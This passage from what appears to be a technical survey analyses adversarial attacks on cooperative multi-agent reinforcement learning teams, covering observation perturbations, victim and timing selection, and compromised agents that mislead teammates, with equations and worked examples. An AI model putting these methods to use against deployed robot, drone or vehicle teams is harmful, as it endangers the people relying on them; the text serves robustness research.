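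Even the one-step problem is nonconvex, because f and the actors are both neural networks. Pham and colleagues write that projected gradient descent can solve it efficiently, but in general it can guarantee at best a stationary point, where no small allowed change improves the objective to first order. In the V-shaped example, the starting corner determines which of two equally close actions the search finds. Running the search from several corners and keeping the best result would reduce the risk of a poor solution, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of runs.

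The attacker also needs gradients of the victims' actors. Pham and colleagues suggest estimating them without access to the networks, by perturbing each observation entry slightly and recording how the action changes. If an observation has 100 entries, each gradient takes 101 queries, so 30 iterations would require about 3,000 queries at every time step. An attacker who can query a deployed agent that often already has extensive access to it.

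Pham and colleagues also claim that if the attacker picks the victims in advance, the attack on each one can run independently, without the other agents' observations. However, the model takes the state and joint action of the whole team as input. An attacker who sees only one victim's observations would have to train a model that predicts the effect of that agent alone. An extension of c-MBA chooses new victims at each time step.

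### Attacks that use only observations, or nothing

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) removes most of these requirements. The attacker can add small perturbations to deployed agents' observations but cannot access the agents' networks, actions or rewards, or use the training environment. The attacker tries to make the agents disagree about what is happening, assuming that cooperation depends on consistent information.

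In the first attack, called Misalign, the attacker records observations and trains a network g to reconstruct each agent's observation from those of its teammates. The reconstruction error is

J(o) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²,

where o₋ᵢ stands for the observations of every agent except i. The error is low when the agents' readings agree in the usual way. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent to find perturbations that make it as large as possible within an ℓ∞ budget. If two agents observe the same object, for example, the attack would shift its apparent position in opposite directions.

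The second attack, Hadamard, does not require the attacker to see the observations. It takes its perturbations from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two rows' matching entries add up to zero. With four observation entries, one agent could receive (ε, ε, ε, ε) and another (ε, −ε, ε, −ε). These perturbations have the same sign in half the entries and opposite signs in the other half.

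The beam example shows how effective disagreement can be against continuous actions. Suppose each robot sets its speed equal to its reading of a shared target speed, which is 0. With ε = 0.1, Misalign would push one reading to 0.1 and the other to −0.1, lowering Q to −0.04. No attack with this budget can lower Q further, and the attacker does not need to know the critic or the actors. Shifting both readings in the same direction would not reduce the team's reward.

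Andam and colleagues evaluated the attacks on teams trained with MAPPO or QMIX across 22 tasks: ten in level-based foraging (where agents collect food on a grid), six in a simulated robotic warehouse and six in StarCraft. The comparison included random noise, a white-box attack and an "imitation" attack that trains a copy of the victims' policy from their observations and actions.

In six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of the two new attacks matched or outperformed the imitation attack, which uses more information. Misalign also came close to the white-box attack in two of the StarCraft tasks, and 1,000 time steps of recorded observations were enough for it to produce a strong attack. On some foraging tasks, the attacks lengthened episodes by up to 286 percent at the largest budget. Measuring reward alone could miss part of this harm if the team still finishes its task.

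Misalign works less well when agents see little of what their teammates see, because the network then has trouble reconstructing their observations. In those conditions, Hadamard was often as good or better, but it had no clear advantage over random noise in three of the six StarCraft tasks, including the one with the largest team. Misalign remained strong as long as the attacker could perturb at least half the agents.

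None of the 22 tasks has continuous actions. Foraging and warehouse agents choose from short lists of moves on a grid, and StarCraft agents also choose from lists. Neither attack uses the agents' actions, so an attacker could apply both to a team such as Ant without modification. Even a small disagreement between readings would then change the motor commands, because it would not have to be large enough to switch an agent from one listed action to another. Whether those changes would make the robot fall depends on how the actors use the conflicting readings, and neither attack uses information about that.

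## Choosing which agents to perturb, and when

The attacks described so far either fix the victims in advance or, like SAJA, pick them at random. The choice of victim can matter a great deal when agents have different roles. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Zhang (2022) let an attacker replace the actions of units in a StarCraft team of one large unit and eight small ones. The team won 99.5 percent of its battles without interference. Replacing the large unit's action in about 4 of 44 time steps cut the win rate almost to zero. When the victims were two of the small units, the team still won about half its battles, although the attacker changed about 15 of each victim's actions.

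### A discrete choice on top of a continuous search

Suppose that an attacker may perturb m of n agents. In the notation of c-MBA, with f as the learned model of the environment, the attacker's problem at one time step is

minimize ‖f(s, a) − s_fail‖² over δ and w, subject to

aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ + wᵢδᵢ), ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, wᵢ ∈ {0, 1}, w₁ + … + wₙ = m.

Each switch wᵢ is 1 if agent i is a victim and 0 if the agent's actor receives the clean observation. The problem is mixed-integer because the switches are whole numbers and the perturbations are real vectors. Once the attacker fixes the switches, only c-MBA's continuous search remains, but the switches themselves have no gradient. Ant with two victims has six possible sets of victims, a team of 25 with five victims has 53,130, and a team of 100 with ten victims has about 1.7 × 10¹³. Each set has its own nonconvex search at every time step.

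Ranking the agents one by one does not solve the problem, because they can do more harm together than separately. Suppose that three agents have the critic

Q = −(a₁ − a₂)² − 2.5a₃²,

that their clean actions are all 0, and that the attacker can move each victim's action by up to 1. Agent 3 is the most harmful single victim, since it can lower Q by 2.5, while agents 1 and 2 can each lower it by only 1. With two victims, however, the best choice is agents 1 and 2, which can move in opposite directions and lower Q by 4. Any pair that includes agent 3 lowers it by 3.5.

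*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers large teams in which the attacker replaces the policies of chosen agents, and describes choosing the most vulnerable agents as NP-hard. The method separates this choice from training the harmful policies, and selects agents with a greedy algorithm and reinforcement learning. It also learns a value function that predicts how vulnerable each agent is. The paper argues that this is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because it requires records of the system's behavior that defenders can obtain more easily.

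### Replacing the switches with weights

Pham and colleagues replace each switch with a weight between 0 and 1, so that the whole problem has a gradient. A network with parameters θ takes the state as input and computes a score zᵢ for each agent. A softmax function turns the scores into weights:

Wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The attacker repeatedly takes a projected gradient step on the perturbations and a gradient step on θ, both of which reduce the predicted distance to the failure state. It then selects the m agents with the largest weights, applies their perturbations in full and does not perturb the other agents.

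The final attack therefore differs from the one the search evaluated. If four agents have equal weights and ε is 0.05, the search tests changes of at most 0.0125 per observation entry, but the attack applies changes of up to 0.05. The agent that reacts most strongly to a small perturbation may not be the most vulnerable to a larger one. The search also computes each agent's perturbation assuming that every other agent will be slightly perturbed. Pham and colleagues partly correct for this in a second version, which runs the ordinary c-MBA search again on the selected agents. This version performed at least as well as the simpler one.

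The weights can also miss agents that are harmful only in combination. In the three-agent example, a weighted attack with full perturbations in the worst directions lowers Q by (W₁ + W₂)² + 2.5W₃². Since the weights add up to 1, the attack lowers Q most when agent 3 has all the weight. A gradient search that starts from equal weights also moves towards agent 3. An attacker choosing two agents then adds either agent 1 or agent 2 to agent 3, and misses the best pair, agents 1 and 2.

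#### Why checking every set can do worse

Pham and colleagues compared the learned choice with three alternatives: a fixed set of victims, a random set at each step, and a "greedy" choice that runs a c-MBA search for every possible set and keeps the set whose predicted next state is closest to failure. On HalfCheetah with six agents and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the learned choice reduced the team's reward by 33 percent more than fixed victims, 80 percent more than random ones and 35 percent more than greedy ones. The table shows the reward loss under each method, calculated from these margins and the largest ones reported for Ant.

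| Choice of victims | HalfCheetah, six agents | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed | 75 | 77 |
| Greedy | 74 | 17 |
| Random | 56 | 27 |

The Ant figures are less reliable because the paper reports 267 percent both as the advantage over randomly chosen victims and as the gain from running the search a second time. One of the two may be a mistake.

On Ant, the greedy choice did less damage than random victims. If the searches were exact and the model accurate, no other set of victims could bring the next state closer to failure, but the best set for one step may not be the best over an episode. Suppose that perturbing a left leg tilts a robot by 1 unit and perturbing a right leg tilts it by −1, that 90 percent of the tilt carries over to the next step, and that the robot falls at a tilt of 4. Perturbing the left leg every time gives tilts of 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and 4.10, so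 the robot falls at the fifth step. If the failure state is defined only by zero velocity, and the leg with the larger effect on velocity alternates from step to step, the greedy attacker alternates between the legs too, and the tilt never exceeds 1.

Errors in the model may add to the problem, because an attacker that compares several imperfect predictions and takes the lowest tends to pick a set of victims whose effect the model overestimates.

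The learned method minimizes the same one-step distance, so it does not account for later steps either. It may keep the same victims for longer, because a network tends to output similar weights for similar states. Counting how often each method switches victims would test this explanation.

The experiments provide little evidence about large teams. With six agents, there are at most 20 possible sets of any given size, so an attacker can check them all. The greedy method performs poorly because of what it optimizes, not because of the number of sets.

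### Evolving victims and actions together

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for the victims and their most harmful actions at the same time. Their method, RTCA, attacks observations in StarCraft and can choose new victims at every time step. It uses differential evolution, an optimization method that improves a population of candidate solutions without gradients. Each candidate lists m victims and an action for each. The search works as follows:

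1. Draw 400 random candidates.
2. For each candidate x, pick three candidates p, q and r at random and compute the mutant v = p + 0.5(q − r).
3. Mix entries of v and x at random to form a trial candidate.
4. Estimate the team's value under the trial's actions, leaving all other agents' actions unchanged. Keep the trial if its value is lower than that of the candidate it would replace.
5. Repeat the last three operations for a set number of rounds, then return the best candidate.

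With the two-agent critic Q = −(a₁ − a₂)², the candidate x = (0.5, 0.1) has a Q of −0.16. If p = (0.2, −0.1), q = (0.8, 0.4) and r = (0.4, 0.8), the mutant is (0.4, −0.3), where Q is −0.49. If the trial takes both entries from the mutant, it replaces x because its Q is lower. The steps are long while the candidates are spread out and get shorter as the candidates gather around a low point.

A large population also makes the search less dependent on its starting point. In the earlier example with a narrow dip at (0.3, 0.3), there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of 400 random candidates lands in the part of the dip where Q is below −4, the value at the worst corners. This advantage disappears in higher dimensions. With eight action entries, all 400 candidates would almost certainly miss a dip of the same radius.

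The arithmetic in the second operation suits continuous actions better than StarCraft's lists of agents and actions. The midpoint between two torques is another torque, and its effect is often in between as well. In StarCraft, however, agent 3 is not a compromise between agents 2 and 4, and no action is halfway between moving north and attacking an enemy.

#### A value function that covers bad actions

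The search needs a good estimate of the team's value when some agents act badly. QMIX's own estimates are unreliable in such cases, as Lin and colleagues found. Zhou and Liu therefore train a separate network Q̃ with SARSA, a method named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. They run the trained team with occasional random actions and adjust the network to bring

Q̃(s, a) close to r + γQ̃(s′, a′),

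where a′ is the joint action that the team actually takes next. The random actions give the network some experience of mistakes. Once RTCA has chosen the victims and their target actions, it perturbs each victim's observation with a single sign-gradient step.

Zhou and Liu tested RTCA with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 32 battles per setting. The table shows the share of battles won by QMIX teams on two maps. "PAAD" is a team version of PA-AD, described earlier. The other attacks picked new victims at random at every step.

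| Attack | Eight identical units, 1 victim | Eight identical units, 2 victims | Two unit types, 1 victim | Two unit types, 2 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Projected gradient descent | 87% | 52% | 61% | 19% |
| PAAD | 77% | 52% | 65% | 10% |
| RTCA | 84% | 29% | 32% | 0% |

With one victim, RTCA had a clear lead on the map with two unit types, about 2.4 standard errors ahead of projected gradient descent. With identical units, PAAD did slightly better than RTCA, possibly by chance. RTCA also chooses its target actions differently from the other attacks, so the table does not isolate the benefit of choosing victims.

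The value function used in the attack made a large difference against some teams. Zhou and Liu tested RTCA against a team trained with VDN, which adds up the agents' separate values to get the team value. With one victim on the map with two unit types, the team won 42 percent of its battles when RTCA used VDN's own estimates and 6 percent when it used the SARSA network.

An attacker could have solved these small problems exactly by trying every combination. On the same map, each of the eight agents has at most 13 useful actions: four moves, stopping and attacking any of eight enemies. There are only 104 combinations of agent and action with one victim, fewer than the 400 candidates in the initial population, and 4,732 with two. Differential evolution becomes useful when there are many victims, or when the actions are continuous and the attacker cannot list them.

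#### The version for continuous actions

*Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (Zhou, Liu and two co-authors, 2024) extended the approach. According to the abstract, the method uses worst-case joint actions to identify "critical agents" at each time step, then perturbs them with a targeted attack. It adds gradient information to differential evolution and SARSA. The abstract reports stronger attacks than existing methods against teams trained with two algorithms in three environments, two of them related to industry. It gives no figures and does not explain how the gradients and differential evolution work together.

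Differential evolution could propose victims and rough actions, and the critic's gradient could then refine the actions. RTCA could not refine actions this way because its actions were discrete. Two other parts of RTCA have to change for continuous actions. Its targeted attack raises the probability of one listed action and lowers that of another, so the new attack needs a different measure, such as the distance between the victim's output and the target. During SARSA training, the agents have to explore by making random changes to real-valued vectors instead of choosing randomly from a list.

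### Choosing a victim without its parameters

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, train a policy to choose one victim at each time step and the action that victim should take. Their method, AdapAM, uses one network to pick the victim from the state of the environment, then another to pick the harmful action given the state and that victim. On a StarCraft map with 27 agents and 30 enemies, the two networks score 27 agents and then about 35 actions, whereas a single network choosing both at once would have to score about 945 pairs.

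The attacker trains both networks with soft actor-critic, using the negative of the team's reward. As in PA-AD, the perturbation is part of this training, so the policy can learn to avoid unreachable targets. To compute perturbations without the victims' parameters, the attacker trains a proxy for each agent by imitation. A second network tries to tell the proxy's actions from the real agent's, and the proxy learns to make that impossible. The attacker then finds a perturbed observation õ that minimizes

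‖o − õ‖ + max( max Z(a | õ) − Z(ã | õ), 0 ),

where Z is the proxy's score for an action, ã is the target action and the inner maximum covers all other actions. The second term is zero once the proxy ranks the target first, so the attacker looks for a small change that achieves this.

The attacker needs extensive access, although Chen and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box. It must run many training episodes with the real team, see the environment's state and receive the team's reward.

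AdapAM was tested on four StarCraft tasks, two football tasks and two particle tasks. On the map with eight identical units, it cut the win rate from 100 percent to zero, while a reimplementation of the 2024 method by Zhou, Liu and their co-authors cut it to 17 percent. In the particle task where agents spread out over landmarks, AdapAM lowered the reward from −547 to −1,059, and the 2024 method lowered it to −1,018. With 27 agents, AdapAM reduced the win rate from 94 to 28 percent by perturbing one agent at each step, while random perturbations of all 27 reduced it to 23 percent.

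These results all come from attacks on QMIX teams, which choose from lists of actions even in the particle tasks, so none of them covers continuous actions. The perturbation also depends on the scores of the listed actions. For a continuous team, the second network would have to output a vector, and the attacker could replace the ranking term with the distance between the proxy's output and that vector. The method would then resemble PA-AD with the added step of choosing which agents to perturb.

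### Choosing the time steps

An attacker may also want to interfere as rarely as possible. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives each time step t a switch bₜ, equal to 0 or 1, and adds the perturbation δₜ to the agent's observation only when bₜ = 1. The attacker minimizes the agent's expected return while limiting the number of steps attacked. Choosing steps has the same form as choosing victims, except that an attack at one step changes all the states that follow. There are about 3.3 million ways to choose ten steps to attack in a 25-step episode.

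For discrete actions, the paper's rule of thumb is to attack when the policy has a strong preference:

max π(a | s) − min π(a | s) > threshold.

The rule assumes that an agent with nearly equal preferences among its actions loses little by taking a different one. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the rule requires attacks in about a quarter of all steps and works only with discrete actions.

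A deterministic actor such as MADDPG's outputs one action vector and gives no preferences over other actions. A Gaussian policy assigns a probability density to every action, but the difference between the highest and lowest densities does not indicate when an attack would matter. For one motor with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest density is 1/(0.2√(2π)), or about 2.0, and the lowest is practically zero. Many PPO agents use the same standard deviation for every observation, so the difference is the same in every state, and a threshold on it would trigger an attack either at every step or never.

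An attacker with a critic could instead use the critic's gradient to estimate how much an attack would lower Q, and decide from that whether to attack. But where the gradient is close to zero, the attacker has to run the full search before deciding.

#### Why a large gap can be misleading

Hu and Zhang show that even an exact gap can lead an attacker to choose the wrong step. In one of their examples, an agent with two actions can earn at most 50. It can still earn 48 if the attacker forces the other action at step A, and 49 if the attacker does so at step B, so an attacker using the gap would choose A. But a forced action at B leads the agent to a later step C, where another forced action lowers its return to −100. As in the earlier ledge example, the Q-values don't reflect this because they are calculated as if there were no later attacks.

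Their alternative is to train the victims' harmful policies by reinforcement learning, with the reward

−r − λ · (number of actions changed at this step),

where a larger λ makes attacks rarer. In a StarCraft team of 25 with five victims, attacking each victim in about 4 of 58 steps cut the win rate from 98.4 percent to between 16 and 19 percent. The gap rule attacked each victim in 5 to 7 of 50 steps and left the team winning 43 percent. With only one victim, even attacks in most time steps left the team winning about two thirds of its battles. Hu and Zhang chose the victims beforehand and left the joint choice of victims and actions for future work.

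With continuous actions, their penalty has the same exact-match problem as Liu and Lai's measure of loss. The attacking policy would incur the penalty λ at every step, even for a negligible change, so it needs a separate output that determines whether to attack.

#### Learning or predicting the right moment

In the "antagonist" attack by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained to minimize the agent's return chooses at each step whether to attack and which action to induce. It needed to attack fewer than five steps on four MuJoCo tasks, each with a single agent.

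The "critical point" attack chooses when to attack by predicting the consequences. The attacker learns a model of the environment, simulates every possible sequence of forced actions over the next few steps, and compares the later state with the one expected without an attack. It attacks only if the difference exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulator, where the attacker compared states by the car's distance from the center of the road, one attacked step was enough. Simulating every sequence requires a finite list of actions, so with continuous actions an attacker would have to try a sample or a grid.

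*Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies prediction to teams, including a MADDPG team with continuous actions. Its attack, SKKA, controls the victims' actions directly and reverses the sign of each one, so it doesn't have to search over actions. In the task, three agents have 25 steps to cover three landmarks. SKKA simulates attacking all three agents for ten consecutive steps from every possible starting time, and keeps the starting time that most changes the final distances to the landmarks. It then simulates attacking each agent separately over that period to rank the victims. The search takes 28 simulated episodes, plus one without an attack.

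Over 1,000 episodes, attacking all three agents increased the distance measure by 84.4 percent and lowered the reward by 29.7 percent, from −1.51 to about −1.96. Attacking only the top-ranked agent increased the distance measure by 41.2 percent and lowered the reward by 11.1 percent. This reward loss is 37 percent of the loss from attacking all three agents, only slightly more than a one-third share. Choosing the victim carefully therefore seems to have added little to the reward loss, perhaps because the three agents have the same role.

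Reversing an action may do much less harm than the most damaging change an attacker could make. In the beam example, reversing the clean action (0, 0) changes nothing, and reversing (0.5, 0.5) leaves the two speeds equal. An agent that has reached its landmark needs only small movements, so reversing them does little harm. This may be why the best period to attack was steps 9 to 18, not the last ten steps, in the episode the paper describes in detail. The best period could be different for a stronger attack.

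SKKA did much more damage in StarCraft, where it brought the win rate on one map to zero by attacking all agents in about 14 percent of time steps. This difference may come from the tasks rather than the discrete actions, because a lost unit stays lost for the rest of the battle, while an agent pushed away from a landmark can turn back. The walking robots in the MuJoCo tasks also have continuous actions, but a few well-timed perturbations may be enough to cause a fall, which can end the episode.

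## One compromised agent that misleads its team

An attacker who has compromised an agent controls it without a perturbation budget but does not alter its teammates. The attacker could join an open system legitimately, for example by driving their own car among self-driving ones, or hijack a member of a team, such as one drone in a swarm.

A compromised agent harms its team both by failing to do its part and by misleading the teammates who respond to it. Suppose two robots carry the beam from the earlier examples, and the team loses (a₁ − a₂)² at every step. Robot 2 copies the speed robot 1 had one step earlier. If the attacker takes over robot 1 and alternates between 1 and −1, robot 2 always moves at full speed in the opposite direction from robot 1, and the team loses 4 per step. If robot 2 ignored its partner and stayed at 0, the team would lose only 1 per step.

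### An ordinary learning problem

Because the teammates' networks no longer change, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment. If agent 1 is compromised, the state changes with probability

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = E[ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ],

where the expectation is over the actions that the teammates choose in state s. The attacker then trains agent 1 to maximize −r with any single-agent method. If the teammates' networks have memory, its contents count as part of the state.

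This approach needs no gradients through the teammates' networks, so the attacker doesn't need their parameters. It also handles long horizons, because the agent learns from the whole discounted return. In the earlier ledge example, a one-step attacker never pushes the robot to the edge, but a trained policy can learn to do so because the later fall counts towards its return.

The main drawback is that training can take tens of millions of time steps. A physical team running at ten steps per second would need 23 days for 20 million, so attackers usually need a simulator. Training may also miss the most damaging policy. With continuous actions, a Gaussian policy mostly tries commands close to its current ones, so it can settle on a pattern of movement that no small change improves.

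*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies teams that follow one central policy and contain hidden compromised members. It uses the term "response gap" for the distance between an actual attack and the worst one. In its "insider" model, a worst-case attacker needs neither randomness nor memory, but a compromised agent that sees only its own observations may still benefit from memory.

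### Where the idea came from

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced this kind of attack in two-player games between simulated robots with continuous actions. In each game, they froze one player that other researchers had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, then trained an opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps. The opponent received a reward only at the end of a game.

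In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The attacker, trained to play the blocker, lies contorted on the ground and never stands up. The runner observes the positions of the blocker's joints, and it usually fails to reach the finish line. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

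| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner sees a fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner cannot see the blocker's position, it does worse against a normal opponent but becomes almost unbeatable against the attacker. The attacker therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, without physically blocking it. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of these games, so unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the result.

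The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose competitive games. They point out that in a collaborative task such as driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable because it has to rely on other agents. A successful attack on a team therefore does not necessarily show that training left a flaw in the teammates' policies.

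### Adversarial Minority Influence

In a team, the attacker must mislead several agents at once, and these agents also influence one another. Li, Guo and colleagues developed Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) for this case in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), which *Neural Networks* published in 2025. The name comes from social psychology, where a persistent minority can win over a majority.

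AMI gives the compromised agent an extra reward for pushing its teammates towards harmful actions. During training, the attacker needs the environment's state, the teammates' actions and a reward that measures the damage. Once deployed, the compromised agent uses only its own observations.

#### Measuring influence in one direction

The attacker first trains a network to predict each teammate's next action aᵢ′ from the current state s, the compromised agent's action a₁ and the teammates' current actions a₋₁. A natural measure of influence is the mutual information between a₁ and aᵢ′, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

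I(a₁; aᵢ′ | s, a₋₁) = H(aᵢ′ | s, a₋₁) − H(aᵢ′ | s, a₁, a₋₁).

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an action is. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can also be high because the compromised agent has adapted to its teammates. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a teammate that goes left 20 percent of the time and right 80 percent, whatever anyone else does. The mutual information is 0 if the compromised agent ignores this teammate and 0.72 bits if it copies the teammate every time, although the teammate behaves the same way in both cases.

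AMI therefore drops the second entropy, which Li and colleagues call "majority influence". In their example, the remaining term is 0.72 bits whatever the compromised agent does, so the agent cannot earn a bonus by copying.

In the example, the compromised agent reacts to its teammate's action, whereas in AMI the teammate responds one step later. In AMI, the dropped term would reward the agent for making its teammates' responses easy to predict, which need not harm the team either.

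#### Replacing unpredictability with a target

Maximizing the remaining entropy would only make the teammates behave more randomly. Up to a constant, this entropy is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a teammate's predicted actions and a uniform distribution. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a target action âᵢ and allow other measures of closeness. The bonus becomes

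B = Σᵢ d( E[ p(aᵢ′ | s, ã₁, a₋₁) ], âᵢ ),

where p is the prediction network's output, d measures closeness, and the expectation is over the actions ã₁ that the compromised agent's current policy might take in that state.

A second learned policy, the "targeted adversarial oracle", takes the state and all current actions as input and outputs a target action for every teammate. Both policies learn with PPO. The oracle maximizes the damage reward r₁, while the compromised agent maximizes r₁ + λB, where λ is the weight of the bonus B. Li and colleagues expect the oracle to output extreme actions for teammates that are easy to influence and modest changes for the others.

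The published equations do not make clear how the oracle learns which targets are harmful. No agent carries out the targets, which affect only the bonus and therefore the compromised agent's next update. The damage within a batch of episodes thus does not depend on which targets the oracle drew, but PPO can learn which targets are better only if the damage depends on them.

#### Discrete and continuous versions

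For discrete actions, d is the negative ℓ1 distance between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. This equals −2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the target, so the bonus rises linearly with p.

With continuous actions, any single action has probability zero, so AMI uses the predicted probability density at the target instead. Suppose a teammate has one motor, the network predicts its next command with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the target is 0.5. If the compromised agent can shift the predicted mean from 0 to 0.4, the density at the target rises from 0.09 to 1.76. If its policy makes that shift half the time, the bonus at every such step is the average of the two densities, 0.92, whichever action the agent takes.

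A density has no fixed upper limit. Its peak is about 2 in this example, 4 for a teammate with two such motors, and 8 for one motor with a standard deviation of 0.05. The right λ therefore depends on the robot, and Li and colleagues list values from 0.01 to 1 for the simulated robots, compared with 0.03 to 0.1 for StarCraft. The density is also close to zero far from the predicted mean. With a target of 1, the compromised agent would earn only 0.02 for the shift to 0.4, so a target too far from the predicted mean gives it little to learn from.

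An alternative is the negative distance between the predicted mean and the target, which has the same slope however far away the target is. In a test on HalfCheetah with six agents, the density, its logarithm and the negative distance all worked about equally well, with the density slightly better.

### Results on simulated robots and in StarCraft

Li and colleagues tested AMI on six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks and six StarCraft tasks. MAPPO had trained all the teams, and unless stated otherwise the attacker controlled the first agent. They compared AMI with three earlier attacks on single agents, which they adapted to teams:

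- the attack by Gleave and colleagues, which is the same as AMI with λ = 0;
- a "saliency" attack that tries to change the others' actions through the part of their observations to which they are most sensitive;
- a "two-critic" attack that estimates its own reward and the others' reward separately, and tries to raise one and lower the other.

All four attacks were trained on the same damage reward, which also measured their success. For the robots, this reward was the negative of the reward for forward speed. For StarCraft, it counted losses on both sides. Each result covers five training runs.

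AMI did best in 10 of the 12 tasks. On HalfCheetah with six agents, where the attacker controls one of the six joints, the reward for forward speed fell from about 2,310 to 73. On a StarCraft map where nine units face nine enemies, the attacker's score rose from −4.4 to 9.0. Li and colleagues repeated the StarCraft test with each of the nine agents compromised in turn, and AMI was the best attack in eight cases.

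These comparisons also provide evidence that plain training misses harmful policies. The final score doesn't include the bonus, so the best policy for the plain training objective must score at least as well as any policy AMI finds. Where AMI scores clearly better, training without the bonus must have failed to find that best policy. However, AMI had more opportunity for tuning, because λ varied between tasks and the attack by Gleave and colleagues has no such setting.

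None of the attacks worked on Ant with four agents. Li and colleagues suggest that the compromised leg may matter too little, or that the other legs may barely respond to it. But c-MBA, described earlier, severely harmed an Ant team by adding small errors to one agent's observations. An attacker in full control of that agent could send any command those errors produced, although it would see less of the state when deployed. The team that c-MBA attacked was trained with MADDPG and may have been more fragile. Or the four attacks may have missed a harmful policy that exists for the MAPPO team too.

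#### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues removed the parts of AMI one at a time on HalfCheetah and the nine-unit StarCraft map. On both, the attack became weaker when they restored the teammates' influence on the compromised agent and when they removed the targets. On HalfCheetah, restoring that influence made AMI worse than the attack by Gleave and colleagues. Using mutual information as the bonus was often worse than using no bonus, and giving that bonus a larger weight made the attack even worse.

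The benefit from targets is harder to interpret because the oracle's training rule is unclear. A test with random targets would show whether the oracle's choices matter or whether any consistent pressure on the teammates helps.

### Ten real robots

To test the attack outside simulation, Li and colleagues used ten small two-wheeled robots that started apart in an arena two meters square and had to gather in one place. Each robot's action consisted of two wheel speeds, and its observation gave the distances and angles to the others. A motion capture system supplied the positions. Li and colleagues trained the team and the attacks in simulation, then ran the fixed networks on the robots.

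Every attack ran ten times on the real robots, from the same ten sets of starting positions. The table shows the attacker's average reward, which is higher when the robots are farther apart.

| Attack | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 47.59 | 4.53 |
| Saliency | 47.56 | 4.21 |
| Two-critic | 47.81 | 5.07 |
| AMI | 53.24 | 2.81 |

AMI leads the next best attack by 5.43, or 11 percent. A paired test, which compares the attacks run by run from the same starting positions, gives t = 4.01 with nine degrees of freedom, so the lead is unlikely to come from chance differences between runs. The ten runs do not show how much the result would change if each attack were retrained from scratch.

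AMI was the only attack that sometimes lured a teammate away from the group. This greatly affects the team's reward, which adds up the distances between all pairs of robots. If nine robots gather at one point and the compromised one stays a meter away, nine pairs are a meter apart. If one teammate joins the compromised robot, the number of such pairs rises to sixteen.

### Misled teammates or a missing one

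The nine-pair case shows that an attacker can score by refusing to join the group, without misleading anyone. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that AMI's experiments do not show whether the team fails because the compromised agent influences the others or because the team has lost a member. In their own tests, making one agent act at random sharply raised the failure rate. Lin and colleagues saw the same in StarCraft, where one randomly acting unit made the team lose almost every battle.

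Li and colleagues partly allow for this in StarCraft. They add an extra agent to each team before training and later compromise that agent, so the team still has its usual number of loyal units. The loyal units' behavior also suggests that the attacker misled them. On a map where the team normally has ten units, they split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and they shot at different enemies instead of concentrating their fire. But the team had trained with eleven members, so some of this disorder could come from losing a member it relied on.

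The robots have no such spare member. HalfCheetah's compromised joint is part of the body that has to run, so the attacker may be able to stop the robot by locking that joint or driving it the wrong way. The three other attacks in the comparison are all trained, so they do not show how much damage a limp or randomly moving joint would do.

AMI's lead over the other attacks is better evidence that it misleads teammates, since all the attacks remove the same agent from the team. But it isn't conclusive, because AMI may just move the compromised agent's joint in a more damaging way. The masking test by Gleave and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations. If the teammates received normal readings in place of those that reveal the compromised agent's position, any remaining damage would come from that agent's direct physical effect.

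### Discrete and continuous teams under the same attack

AMI's experiments cover discrete and continuous actions with the same attack and the same training method for the teams, which few other studies do. They show that AMI's advantage over earlier attacks does not depend on the action type. They do not show which kind of team is more vulnerable, because the scores use different units, only the StarCraft teams received an extra member, and a robot's joints, unlike StarCraft units, can pull directly on their teammates through the robot's body.

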